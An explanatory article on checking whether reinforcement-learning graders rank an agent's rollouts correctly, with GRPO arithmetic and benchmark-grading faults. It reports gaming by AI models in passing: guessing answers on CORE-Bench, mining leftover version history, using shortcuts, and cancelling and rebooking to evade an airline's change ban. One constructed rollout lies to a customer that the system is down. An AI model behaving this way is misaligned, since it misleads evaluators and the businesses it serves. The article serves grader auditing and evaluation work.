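# Testing whether a grader ranks agent rollouts in the right order before training on its scores

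## What a grader ranks, and why order within a group matters

An in-batch ranking test checks, before reinforcement learning starts, whether a grader puts an agent's attempts at the same task in the right order. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, calling tools and reading the results. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, whether or not the developers wanted it. The grader may be a program, a second model trained to predict quality, or a language model with a written rubric.

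The most common form of this training for agents compares several attempts at one task and uses only the differences between their scores. So the grader needs to rank attempts at the same task correctly, and it can do this badly while doing reasonably well on other measures.

### One task, four rollouts

τ2-bench is a benchmark of simulated customer service, in which a second language model plays the customer. In one of its airline tasks a customer wants to move the flights on a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy forbids changes to that class of ticket, and the benchmark expects the agent to refuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes how that model handled the request. It upgraded the ticket to a higher cabin, which the policy allows for every reservation, and then moved the flights, which the policy allows for every class above basic economy. The benchmark scored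 this as a failure.

Suppose a developer uses the same task for training and has the model attempt it four times. (The four attempts here are invented, though the first follows the real case.) Each complete attempt, with its actions, the booking system's replies and the final result, is a rollout. Many papers say "trajectory" instead, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* has "trial" for the attempt and "transcript" for the record of it. The rollouts for one task form a group:

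- A upgrades the cabin and then moves the flights, as the customer wished.
- B explains the policy and refuses.
- C moves the flights on the wrong reservation.
- D cancels the ticket and leaves the customer with no flight at all.

The grader in this example is a verifier, a grader that checks whether a result is correct and usually returns only pass or fail. It compares the booking database at the end of the conversation with the database a refusal would leave. B passes, and the other three fail.

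Looking at the database is a sound choice in itself. As Anthropic points out, an agent can end by announcing that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. The trouble is that this verifier accepts a single final state, which makes it a single-path grader: it rewards one expected solution and rejects other valid ones. If A is a valid solution, its failing mark is a false negative, a correct rollout that the grader rejects. (The opposite error, accepting an incorrect rollout, is a false positive.)

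Whether A is valid, let alone better than B, is open to dispute. Anthropic called the solution legitimate in its launch announcement, but in the model's system card, the technical document released with it, Anthropic said that such sequences reach an outcome the policy was designed to prevent, and treated them as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. When its staff rewrote the policy to rule out any path to a modification, the behaviour stopped. If the airline meant to block every such path, the verifier is right to fail A. The rest of this example assumes that the airline is happy to sell the upgrade, so A serves the customer within the rules and is the best of the four rollouts. That assumption is a reference verdict, a judgement of which of two rollouts is better that is made without the grader's score and is needed before anyone can call the grader's order wrong.

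### From scores to advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the method that turns these four marks into a change in the model. The DeepSeek team introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. Older methods train a second network to predict how well the model will do, and use the prediction as a baseline. GRPO drops that network and takes the group's own average as the baseline. Each rollout receives an advantage, its score relative to its group:

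advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

For the airline group the steps are as follows.

1. The scores are 0 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and 0 for D. Their mean is 0.25.
2. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.75 for B and −0.25 for each of the others.
3. The squares of these differences are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times. They average 0.1875, and the square root, 0.433, is the standard deviation.
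4. Dividing by 0.433 gives B an advantage of +1.73 and A, C and D −0.58 each.

*DeepSeekMath* writes only "std" and doesn't specify which standard deviation it uses. The calculation above uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of rollouts, as *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does for software agents. A program that divides by one less than that number would get +1.5 and −0.5, with the same signs and order.

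Training then raises the probability of rollouts with positive advantages and lowers that of rollouts with negative ones, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains. GRPO clips each update to limit how far the model moves at once, but clipping does not make a negative advantage positive. The model therefore learns to avoid the cabin upgrade exactly as strongly as cancelling the customer's ticket.

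The table sets these advantages beside the ones the group would have had from a verifier that also passed A.

| Rollout | Final result | Verifier's score | Advantage | Advantage if A had also passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Upgraded, flights moved | 0 | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| B | Refused, nothing changed | 1 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| C | Wrong reservation changed | 0 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| D | Ticket cancelled | 0 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

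One wrong mark changed all four numbers. B gets a stronger push than it should, and the two real failures get a weaker one.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives a closed form for pass/fail groups. If k of G rollouts pass, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G. Leaving aside clipping and similar terms, the first update for that task after sampling points from the average failing rollout towards the average passing one, and its length is the standard deviation. In the airline group, the update moves the model towards B and away from the average of A, C and D, even though A is the best rollout.

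By the same formulas, a failing rollout's advantage is −√(k / (G − k)), which is −0.58 with one pass in four and −1.73 with three. So if the model already refuses most of the time, and a single rollout in the group tries the upgrade, training pushes against that rollout three times as hard as in the example. A better solution is likely to be rare when the model first finds it, which is when this penalty is largest. A false negative is penalized only if another rollout in its group passes. If no rollout in the example had refused, all four would have scored 0, every advantage would have been zero, and training would have neither reinforced nor discouraged A.

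An agent's rollout contains many separate decisions, but GRPO gives them all the same advantage. In the original method, every token of the answer gets the same advantage. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes the agent version, in which all the action tokens across all the agent's turns share one advantage. When all four rollouts start with the same step, such as looking up the reservation, the positive and negative pushes on that step roughly cancel because a group's advantages add up to zero. The upgrade occurs only in A, so no other rollout offsets the push against it.

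### How agent training uses GRPO now

*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question. Agents are slower and more expensive to run, so their groups are smaller. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as fast becoming the standard for training agents, with a group of complete trajectories for each task. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), a training step covers about 50 tasks, with 16 rollouts for each task the agent failed in every recent trial, 8 for each with mixed results and 5 for each where it always succeeded. In groups this small, one wrong score moves the mean a lot.

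Several variants change the arithmetic, but the two described here still give A a negative value. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which would give B +0.75 and the others −0.25. Another compares each rollout's score with the average of the rest of its group, which would give B +1 and the others −0.33.

Some newer methods don't use groups. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains on one rollout per task, because a group can't be used until its slowest rollout finishes, and brings back the second network as the baseline. It reports better results than GRPO on coding and reasoning benchmarks, and the method was used to train GLM-5.2, a large open model. Order within a task probably matters just as much with this method. The baseline predicts the score the model usually earns from that point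 in that task, so an upgrade marked 0 would still fall below it wherever refusals usually pass.

### Inversions and ties

The grader makes two kinds of error in the airline group. One is an inversion, where it scores the worse of A and B higher. The other is a tie, where it gives two rollouts the same score although one is better. This happens with A and C, and with A and D. The grader orders B correctly against C and D. It also gives C and D equal scores, which is correct if they are equally bad.

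An inversion teaches the model to favour the worse behaviour, while a tie gives it no basis for preferring either. Auriel W's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* gives a practical example of a tie, in which a reward function clips or rounds its scores so that a great action and a mediocre one both return +1.0.

Pass/fail verifiers produce many ties because they have only two possible scores. Repairing the airline verifier so that it passes A would replace the inversion with a tie between A and B, and training would still not push the model toward the better service.

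When every rollout in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that task in that step. If the model succeeds with probability p, this happens in a group of G rollouts with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is about two-thirds for a success rate of 5% and groups of eight. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight, on a large collection of mathematics problems with measured solve rates. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) note in *Where to Start, How to Move* that groups in which every rollout fails are common early in training on long tasks. Some of these equal scores are correct, and they count as ties here only where one rollout really was better.

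Some failed attempts at a software repair find the relevant code and come close to a fix, while others achieve little. When they all get the same score, this difference is lost. Wu and colleagues try to recover it by having the model compare rollouts that share a verdict and adding a small bonus or deduction based on the result. In their main setting, only failed rollouts are adjusted, by at most 0.15. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, this raised the average accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model from 32.1% to 34.7% in the longer of two training runs.

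The method keeps every passing rollout above every failing one by design, so it cannot repair an inversion that the verifier caused. In the airline group, A could rise to 0.15, above C and D, but the bonuses and deductions cancel out, so the group mean stays at 0.25 and A's advantage stays negative. Finer scores help break ties, but fixing an inversion between a pass and a fail requires changing the verdict.

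### Why tracking difficulty is not enough

A grader's scores can agree closely with true quality across a set of tasks and still give no usable order within any of them. Suppose there are two tasks with two rollouts each, and quality runs from 0 to 1. On the easy task, the rollouts' true quality is 0.9 and 0.8, and the grader gives them 0.8 and 0.9. On the hard task, their true quality is 0.2 and 0.1, and the grader gives them 0.1 and 0.2. Across all four rollouts, the grader's scores have a correlation of 0.96 with true quality, which most people would take as a sign of an excellent grader, even though it inverts the order of both pairs.

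GRPO uses only the part of the grader's scores that is wrong. Bay and Yearick note in their derivation that adding the same amount to every score in a group changes nothing, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The difference in scores between the easy task and the hard one is removed in this way, since it shifts every score in a group equally. On both tasks, this leaves a gap of 0.1 in favor of the worse rollout, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.05 gives +1 to the worse rollout and −1 to the better one.

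A language model with a rubric could plausibly end up like this if it gives high marks to anything that looks finished, since rollouts on easy tasks nearly always look finished. A verifier can have the same fault. On a task where one rollout in four should pass, it may pass one in four but pick the wrong one. If it did this on every task, its pass rates would still match the true ones. Agreement within tasks therefore needs to be measured separately from agreement across tasks.

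Tracking difficulty is still useful because it lets a developer give hard tasks more rollouts. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* does this, and of 112 tasks on which all four preliminary trials had failed, 70 produced a group with both passes and failures in the first round of training. A mixed group makes learning possible, but what the model learns depends on which rollouts passed.

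### The test in brief

A developer can use the in-batch ranking test to look for these errors before they reach the model. The developer samples tasks, collects several rollouts of each from the model about to be trained, and scores them with the grader that training will use. People or systems that cannot see those scores then judge which of two rollouts on the same task is better. The developer counts how often the grader's order matches these reference verdicts and how often there is an inversion or a tie. The developer then looks for the cause of each inversion, which may lie in the grader, the task or the reference verdict, and repeats the comparison after any repair.

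The name is descriptive, and the field has no settled term for the procedure. It draws on work in reward design, verifier auditing, benchmark auditing and model-based judging. "In-batch" means that the test uses the kind of rollouts a training batch would contain. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a batch as the groups for all the sampled tasks, but the test compares a rollout only with others from its own group, because GRPO does the same.

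## Why a grader that expects one solution path marks down better ones

Developers usually build a grader around an existing solution, such as a finished bug fix or a published figure, and check whether the agent produces the same result. The grader then checks for incidental details of that reference solution as well as what the task requires. An agent that solves the task differently can therefore fail, even if its solution is better, since any better solution must differ from the reference somewhere.

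The airline verifier compared rollouts against a database state that included an incidental detail of one solution. Software tests, answer keys, lists of required steps and score thresholds can have the same fault.

### Tests written for one particular fix

SWE-bench Verified draws its problems from issues that developers have already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its code has to pass all of them. Some tests fail on the old code and pass on a correct fix. Others pass both before and after the fix, and catch damage to the rest of the program.

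The tests come from the original pull request, the set of changes a developer submitted to fix the issue. The developer wrote the tests to check that fix and had no reason to allow for others.

One of the problems, pylint-4551, concerns a program that draws diagrams of Python classes. The program ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds, and the issue asks for diagrams that show them. The developer who fixed it wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, but the issue never mentions that name. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many valid solutions fail here with an import error. The error occurs while the test file is loading, so none of its tests run and the result doesn't show whether the diagrams are right.

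Anthropic describes a similar fault in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks such as building software from source. A task requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the tests check only one location.

A second SWE-bench problem, sympy-18199, has tests for work the agent wasn't asked to do. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` solves xⁿ = a mod p for x. The issue describes a bug where the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The original pull request fixed this bug and two other issues, and the benchmark uses the tests for all three even though its problem description includes only the first. OpenAI found that models often made the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

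An agent can still pass tests like these if it knows the original fix. In a third problem, django-14725, the tests need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later Django version. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each could reproduce details of some original fixes, in places word for word.

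Rejecting good rollouts because they differ from the reference harms training more than rejecting them at random. Suppose a group contains two equally sound fixes, but only one passes because it uses the name `get_annotation`, which the model knows from seeing the repository's later history. The update then favours recalling the reference over working from the issue, although recall won't help on a new codebase.

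### Answer keys that are too exact

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The agent sets up the software, runs it and answers questions about the output, often with a number. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains that, because these numbers vary a little between runs, the benchmark's developers ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall.

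This design is sensible, but it doesn't work when a program gives exactly the same number every time. The textbook interval for three runs is the mean plus or minus about five times their standard deviation (4.30 × √(4/3) = 4.97). If all three results are identical, the standard deviation is zero and the interval is a single point. The check is therefore strictest on the most reproducible results, and an agent that rounds a correct answer fails. In Anthropic's example, an agent answered "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…".

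The answer key can also be less precise than the agent's answer. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had to extend the accepted range to cover agents that reported the unrounded result of a computation when the key held a rounded one. In another task, the key held the word "True" as text and the agent gave the logical value True. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) attributes some of the spurious failures to questions that don't specify how many significant digits to report. It also found that models passed CORE-Bench questions by guessing, such as by answering "<0.05" when asked for a p-value, without completing the task. A grader with both faults can rank an agent that guessed above one that ran the whole analysis.

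CORE-Bench is also the best-known example of how much a repaired grader can change a score, although grading explains only part of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and later 95%. Anthropic attributes the rise to grading fixes and a less constrained scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and runs its actions. The benchmark's developers report that replacing their own scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score from 42% to 78%, and that correcting the grading then raised it to 95%. To correct the grading, they checked eight tasks by hand and marked the model's answers correct, and they removed a ninth because its dataset had disappeared from the internet.

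So the grader accounts for 17 of the 53 points, which is the smaller part, but it caused most of the remaining failures. A score of 78% on 45 tasks means ten failures, and the developers counted two after the corrections. The grader had failed just under a fifth of the agent's correct answers.

These errors had gone unnoticed because the best agents scored around 20% when the developers built the benchmark, and an agent that can't install the software never gets far enough to give a correct answer in the wrong format. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, however, often solved tasks with a correct technique slightly different from the one the developers had in mind. Nadgir and colleagues later went through the logs of strong agents and found errors in 15 tasks and exploitable shortcuts in 20, most of which would have been hard to find with weaker agents. A grader that looked accurate on last year's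 model may therefore be much less accurate on the one about to be trained, and the errors will fall on attempts where the newer model does something new.

### Required steps and misplaced thresholds

Some graders check the agent's actions directly. Anthropic describes a common instinct to require a particular sequence of tool calls, and reports that such checks turned out too rigid, since agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't think of. It gives no figures for this. Its own illustrative example shows how easily it happens, though. The task is to repair a login that lets people in with an empty password. Alongside tests for empty and missing passwords, the example grader requires the agent to read a file in a certain folder with the `read_file` tool, change a file with `edit_file` and call `run_tests`. An agent that made the same repair through a command line would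 close the security hole and still miss three required calls. (Anthropic includes these checks to show the full range of graders, and says that coding evaluations in practice rely mostly on tests and a rubric for code quality.)

In the cases so far, the grader was stricter than the instructions. According to Anthropic, the grading contradicted the instructions in several tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The tasks asked agents to optimise to a stated score threshold, but the grading required them to exceed it. Claude and other models that followed the instruction lost marks and scored below models that ignored it.

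The task's design inverts the ranking. If one rollout in a group stops at the threshold as instructed and another continues past it, the one that stopped gets the negative advantage. Training on many such tasks could teach a model that stated limits are unimportant.

METR (2026) reports removing 15 of the 170 tasks in its suite and changing the definitions of 40, about a third of the suite in total. METR says these tasks generally had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on or had errors in the scoring function. It doesn't single out the threshold fault.

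### Two audits of coding benchmarks

Single cases can't show how common these faults are. The best evidence on that comes from OpenAI, which audited two widely used coding benchmarks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. The two audits had different designs, so their headline percentages measure different things.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
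|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Tasks under close review | 138 that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six software engineers per task | Five software engineers per task; separately, AI agents and a researcher |
| Tasks found faulty | 59.4% of the 138 | 249 by the engineers, 200 by the agents and researcher |
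| Share of the whole set | At least 16.4% | 34.1% and 27.4% |

In the SWE-bench Verified audit, another team checked every fault that an engineer reported. Of the 138 problems, 49 (35.5%) had what OpenAI calls narrow tests, which enforce unstated implementation details, as in pylint-4551. Another 26 (18.8%) had wide tests, which check for functionality missing from the description, as in sympy-18199. Seven (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults, bringing the total to 82.

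The 59.4% doesn't extend to all 500 problems, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, and broken tests are one of the main reasons a strong model fails. The 82 problems mean that at least 16.4% of the full set is faulty. The other 362 may contain faults too, since a test that accepts o3's usual solution could still reject a different one.

For reinforcement learning, however, the selected problems may be more relevant than the full set. GRPO learns only from tasks with both passes and failures, and OpenAI's selection includes those tasks along with the ones o3 never solved. The share of faulty tasks could therefore be much higher among the tasks GRPO learns from than in the full set. This is an inference from how the audit chose its problems, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 138 problems o3 solved at least once.

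SWE-bench Verified was itself the product of a clean-up. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark for this kind of fault, and kept 500. At least 82 of those were still faulty. Reading a task and its tests is evidently not enough to find out which valid solutions the tests will reject. The later audit started from problems that a capable model had failed.

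After that audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, and then audited it too. An automated filter read each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents with access to each task's code could run the tests and study the failed attempts. They did this several times per task, and a researcher then made the final judgement. In the other, five engineers judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis. OpenAI escalated their disagreements for further review.

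OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation. The engineers found more faults than the agents did, and the two reviews agreed on the kind of fault in 74% of cases. In some of the broken tasks, though, the tests are too loose rather than too strict, and an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the two counts are much closer, at about 180 for the engineers and 170 for the agents. So roughly a quarter of the benchmark seems to have tests that are too strict, or a description that leaves out or contradicts what the tests require. Tasks that the filter missed would add to that share.

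Both audits count tasks, and a faulty task doesn't fail every correct rollout. Their figures are therefore not false-negative rates, and a developer can't use them directly in a calculation about training. The effect on training depends on which correct rollouts fail.

### Why concentrated error is worse than random error

Let FN be the share of correct rollouts that the grader fails and FP the share of wrong rollouts that it passes. A correct rollout then passes with an average probability of 1 − FN, and a wrong one with FP. The average gap between them is

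gap = (1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FN − FP

If a grader fails 20% of correct work and passes 5% of wrong work, with a pass scored as 1 and a fail as 0, correct work averages 0.80 and wrong work averages 0.05. Many developers would accept a grader with that 0.75 gap.

Whether they should depends on which correct rollouts make up the 20% that fail. If the failures are random, perhaps because a test sometimes times out, every correct rollout has an 80% chance of passing, whatever method the agent used. A good but unusual solution will sometimes fail, but on average over many groups it scores the full 0.75 higher than wrong work.

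If the same 20% consists entirely of alternative solutions, correct rollouts always pass when they follow the expected path and always fail when they take another route. FN is still 20% and the average gap is still 0.75. But alternative solutions now pass 0% of the time and wrong rollouts 5%, so the gap for alternatives is −0.05 and the grader ranks them below wrong rollouts.

The next table applies this to a model that gets half its rollouts right. The advantage is the pass rate minus the average pass rate of all rollouts. That average is 42.5% in both cases. The calculation leaves out the division by the standard deviation and assumes a large group.

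| Kind of rollout | Share of rollouts | Pass rate, random error | Advantage, random error | Pass rate, concentrated error | Advantage, concentrated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, expected path | 40% | 80% | +0.375 | 100% | +0.575 |
| Correct, another path | 10% | 80% | +0.375 | 0% | −0.425 |
| Wrong | 50% | 5% | −0.375 | 5% | −0.375 |

When the grader's errors are random, training pushes the model towards both kinds of correct solution, but when they all fall on the alternative solution, training pushes the model away from it, slightly harder than from wrong answers. Averaging over more rollouts removes random error but doesn't fix this, because the alternative solutions fail every time and their average score stays at zero. As in the airline group, the penalty on the alternative grows as the model gets better at the expected path.

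Both cases have the same overall pass rate, FN, FP and average gap, which are the summary figures a developer would normally look at. The grader also does equally well at ordering pairs of one correct and one wrong rollout. In both cases, it orders a random pair of this kind correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%, inverts it with probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 1%, and gives a tie otherwise.

When both rollouts in a pair are correct and the alternative is better, a grader with random error ranks 16% of pairs in the wrong order, ranks another 16% correctly and ties the rest, so it favors neither rollout on average. If the error is concentrated, the grader ranks all of these pairs in the wrong order.

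Real graders fall between the two cases. A flaky test is close to random error, and the import of `get_annotation` is close to concentrated error, although some agents will happen to choose that name. The CORE-Bench rounding fault is harder to place because a model may round its answers by habit or only occasionally. The 20% in the example is plausible, since the CORE-Bench grader marked nearly that share of correct answers wrong. Random error also harms training, but it doesn't train the model out of one particular way of working.

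### The case for checking the path

Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. This seems right for the coding cases above, but it has two problems as a general rule.

A check on the outcome can be just as narrow as a check on the steps. The airline verifier checks only the final database state, and it still fails the cabin upgrade. The CORE-Bench grader also checked only final answers, so dropping path checks would not have fixed either grader.

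Second, two rollouts can end in the same state when only one of them is acceptable. Another of Anthropic's illustrative graders, for a customer-service agent handling a refund, requires a call that verifies the customer's identity before the refund goes through. If the customer is genuine, an agent that skips the check produces the same refund as one that makes it. But a company that pays refunds without checking will eventually pay a fraudster, so the grader has good reason to require this call. The same goes for permissions, since an agent that reads files it has no right to read may well produce a perfect report.

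CORE-Bench has this problem too. In the 20 tasks with shortcuts, an agent could get the answer, or nearly get it, from existing files without reproducing anything, and its number would match the answer key. Anthropic saw something similar in its own evaluations, where Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by looking through the version history left over from earlier attempts. If a task is meant to test whether the agent can do the work, the grade should also depend on how the agent got its answer.

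Loosening a grader can lead it to reward shortcuts. Suppose a developer widens the grader in the example to accept every alternative solution, and FP rises from 5% to 15% as a side effect. The average gap improves from 0.75 to 0.85, but false positives can also be concentrated. If all the wrong rollouts that pass use one shortcut, that shortcut passes every time and earns the same advantage as a correct solution, and it will often be easier to carry out. Strict checks keep out some of these shortcuts, but they don't catch work that passes its tests and is still poor. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), reviewers judged by hand whether agents' code was good enough to merge into real projects, and often found code that worked correctly but couldn't easily be used as it stood.

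### The airline's side of the flight case

In the flight-booking case, the upgrade is clearly better for the user, as Anthropic's guide to evaluations says, but the airline may see it differently. The model could move the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards, which makes it hard to argue that the airline is simply selling an upgrade. Anthropic's system card describes a second way Opus 4.5 found around the ban on changing basic economy tickets. It would cancel the booking and make a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". An airline that sells cheap tickets on the condition that nobody changes them would lose its reason to sell them if customers could get around that condition.

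The benchmark scores don't resolve this, but they show how much depended on the grading. Anthropic made a corrected version of the airline tasks that addressed the loopholes and several other faults in the set-up and grading.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

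Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level on the original tasks but ten points apart on the corrected ones. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 swapped ranks, though by a margin too small to mean much. The corrections fixed several faults at once, so nobody can tell from these figures how much the loopholes alone had lowered scores. Anthropic advises against using the original airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

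### Telling a real constraint from an accident

`get_annotation` and the identity check differ in whether anyone needs them. That suggests asking two questions about each requirement. Would the person who uses the result reject otherwise good work over that requirement alone? And could the agent have known about it?

If the person would not object to a solution that fails the check, the check only reflects how the reference solution happened to be written. If the person would object and the agent could have known that, the constraint is real and the grader should enforce it, even if it concerns the path. If the person would object but the agent couldn't have known, the constraint is real but the task description is at fault. It helps to state the check without mentioning the reference solution. "The agent must confirm who the customer is before paying out" still makes sense on its own, but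 "The program must contain a function with this particular name" makes sense only if other code calls that function.

"Could have known" has to cover more than the written instructions. OpenAI's reviewers separated gaps in a task from ordinary ambiguity that an agent can resolve by studying the nearby code and the project's conventions. A grader can fairly penalise an agent for ignoring a convention visible in every neighbouring file, even if the instructions don't mention it. A customer-service agent also doesn't need a written rule to know that it shouldn't read other customers' mail. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict, which is a useful check on both answers.

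| What the grader checks | Would good work be unacceptable without it? | Could the agent have known? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function called `get_annotation` | No | No | Accident |
| Fixes for two further SymPy issues | Perhaps, if the maintainers wanted all three at once | No | At best a real requirement missing from the task |
| All the decimals of 96.124991… | No | No | Accident |
| Editing through one particular tool | No | Only if told | Accident |
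| Exceeding a threshold that the task says to reach | Unclear | No, the instruction points the other way | Fault in the task or the grader |
| An identity check before a refund | Yes | Yes, from the company's policy | Real constraint |
| No route at all to a changed flight | For the airline to say | Arguably, from the purpose of the policy | Open |

The rule assumes that somebody can answer its first question, which is not always true. A company can usually answer it for its own agent, but a public benchmark with an invented airline has nobody to ask, so whoever writes the grader decides what the airline would have wanted. Developers should also settle the answer before they see which rollouts it would fail, because knowing that a favourite model used a method makes it easy to find reasons to object to the method or excuse it.

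In the flight case, two careful people could read the original ban and reach opposite verdicts on the same rollout, so a grader trained or written to match one of them would be wrong according to the other. The fix is to reword the policy to match the airline's intent, as Anthropic did.

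## Choosing the rollouts to compare

A grader's fault appears only on rollouts that trigger it. If every rollout in the test refuses to change the basic economy ticket, the airline verifier marks them all correctly, and the developer doesn't learn that it fails the cabin upgrade. The developer therefore needs rollouts from the model that training will start from, rollouts from stronger or different models, and constructed cases whose right order is clear in advance. Only rollouts from the starting model can show how often the grader will err at the start of training. The other two sources help find errors that a modest sample from that model would miss.

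### Groups from the model itself

The developer draws tasks at random from the training set and collects as many rollouts for each task as training will use. The tools, instructions, turn limit and sampling temperature (which controls how much the model's answers vary) should match the training run. The same model can produce a very different mix of solutions and mistakes in a different scaffold, as the CORE-Bench results suggest.

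The scores should come from the same grading path that training will use. Reflection, a company that trains open-weight models, describes its path for software tasks in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The system extracts the agent's patch, applies it in a separate environment and runs the verifier there. Reflection tested its tasks on this whole path because a task that works elsewhere may break under the training system's memory and time limits.

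Some rollouts will have damaged records. NVIDIA's *Rollout Health Checks*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Gym software, describes automatic checks for failed model calls, missing agent turns and token counts that don't add up. The checks don't assess correctness, so a rollout can solve its task and still fail them. Reviewers can't fairly judge a rollout when half its record is missing, so it makes sense to set damaged rollouts aside before drawing pairs. The developer should still count them, since training may score them. If timeouts mostly affect long, careful rollouts, leaving those rollouts out hides a penalty on careful work.

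Even a good sample can miss rare behaviour. If the model finds a better solution in one of every 100 rollouts of a task, a group of eight has about an 8% chance of including one, and a group of 64 has about a 47% chance. Training generates far more rollouts than that. Reflection's run generated over 100 million, enough for a one-in-a-million behaviour to appear about 100 times.

### Rollouts from stronger and different models

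Stronger models produce some of these rare solutions more often, and many of the CORE-Bench faults were found that way. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of healthcare tasks, the developers run several frontier agents on each task before they admit it. They then read the transcripts, with help from a language model, and send a task back for redesign if it has an unintended shortcut or more than one reasonable solution. A developer could use rollouts collected this way in a ranking test.

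For testing a grader, rollouts from a model that works differently can be as useful as rollouts from a stronger one. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a manual review of Claude Sonnet 4.5's rollouts on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The reviewers found no mistakes among the rollouts that the test scripts had passed, but they found successful rollouts that the scripts had marked as failed. In one, the agent added a column at position D, but the script checked only column C. In another, the agent used shell commands instead of the graphical interface, so an agent that always clicks through menus would not have exposed that fault in the script.

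Developers sometimes use strong models only to filter tasks. Reflection discards a terminal task if a strong model can't solve it within a set number of attempts, which removes tasks whose grader rejects everything. A task whose grader accepts only one path can still pass this filter, because the strong model only has to take that path once. So the strong model's failed rollouts on the remaining tasks are also worth reading.

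Rollouts from other models also differ in style. If every pair consists of one rollout from a strong model and one from the model being trained, a grader that just gives higher scores to tidy final messages may appear to rank well. Some pairs should therefore contain two rollouts from the same strong model.

### Constructed cases

The developer can also write rollouts, or edit existing ones, so that one is clearly better than another. The table gives five for the airline task, again assuming that the airline is willing to sell the upgrade. Any rollout that leaves the booking database unchanged passes.

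| Constructed case | What the agent does | Acceptable? | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Explains the policy and refuses | Yes | 1 |
| Valid alternative | Upgrades the cabin, then moves the flights | Yes | 0 |
| Near miss | Upgrades the cabin but never moves the flights | No | 0 |
| Empty submission | Ends without replying | No | 1 |
| Attempt to satisfy the check alone | Falsely tells the customer that the booking system is down | No | 1 |

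Two of these rollouts are acceptable and three are not, so six pairs have a clear order. The verifier orders one pair correctly, scoring the refusal above the near miss. It ties three pairs and inverts the other two, scoring both the empty submission and the false excuse above the upgrade.

Some real graders pass empty submissions. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ2-bench, and 6% on its retail tasks. An agent that outputs all the data it can find scores 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks.

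Reflection runs the simplest of these checks on every terminal task. A script with the reference solution must score 1.0 on all five attempts, and a script that does nothing must score 0.0 on all five. The repeats catch graders that give different scores to the same work. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that reference scripts don't always cover the paths that agents find.

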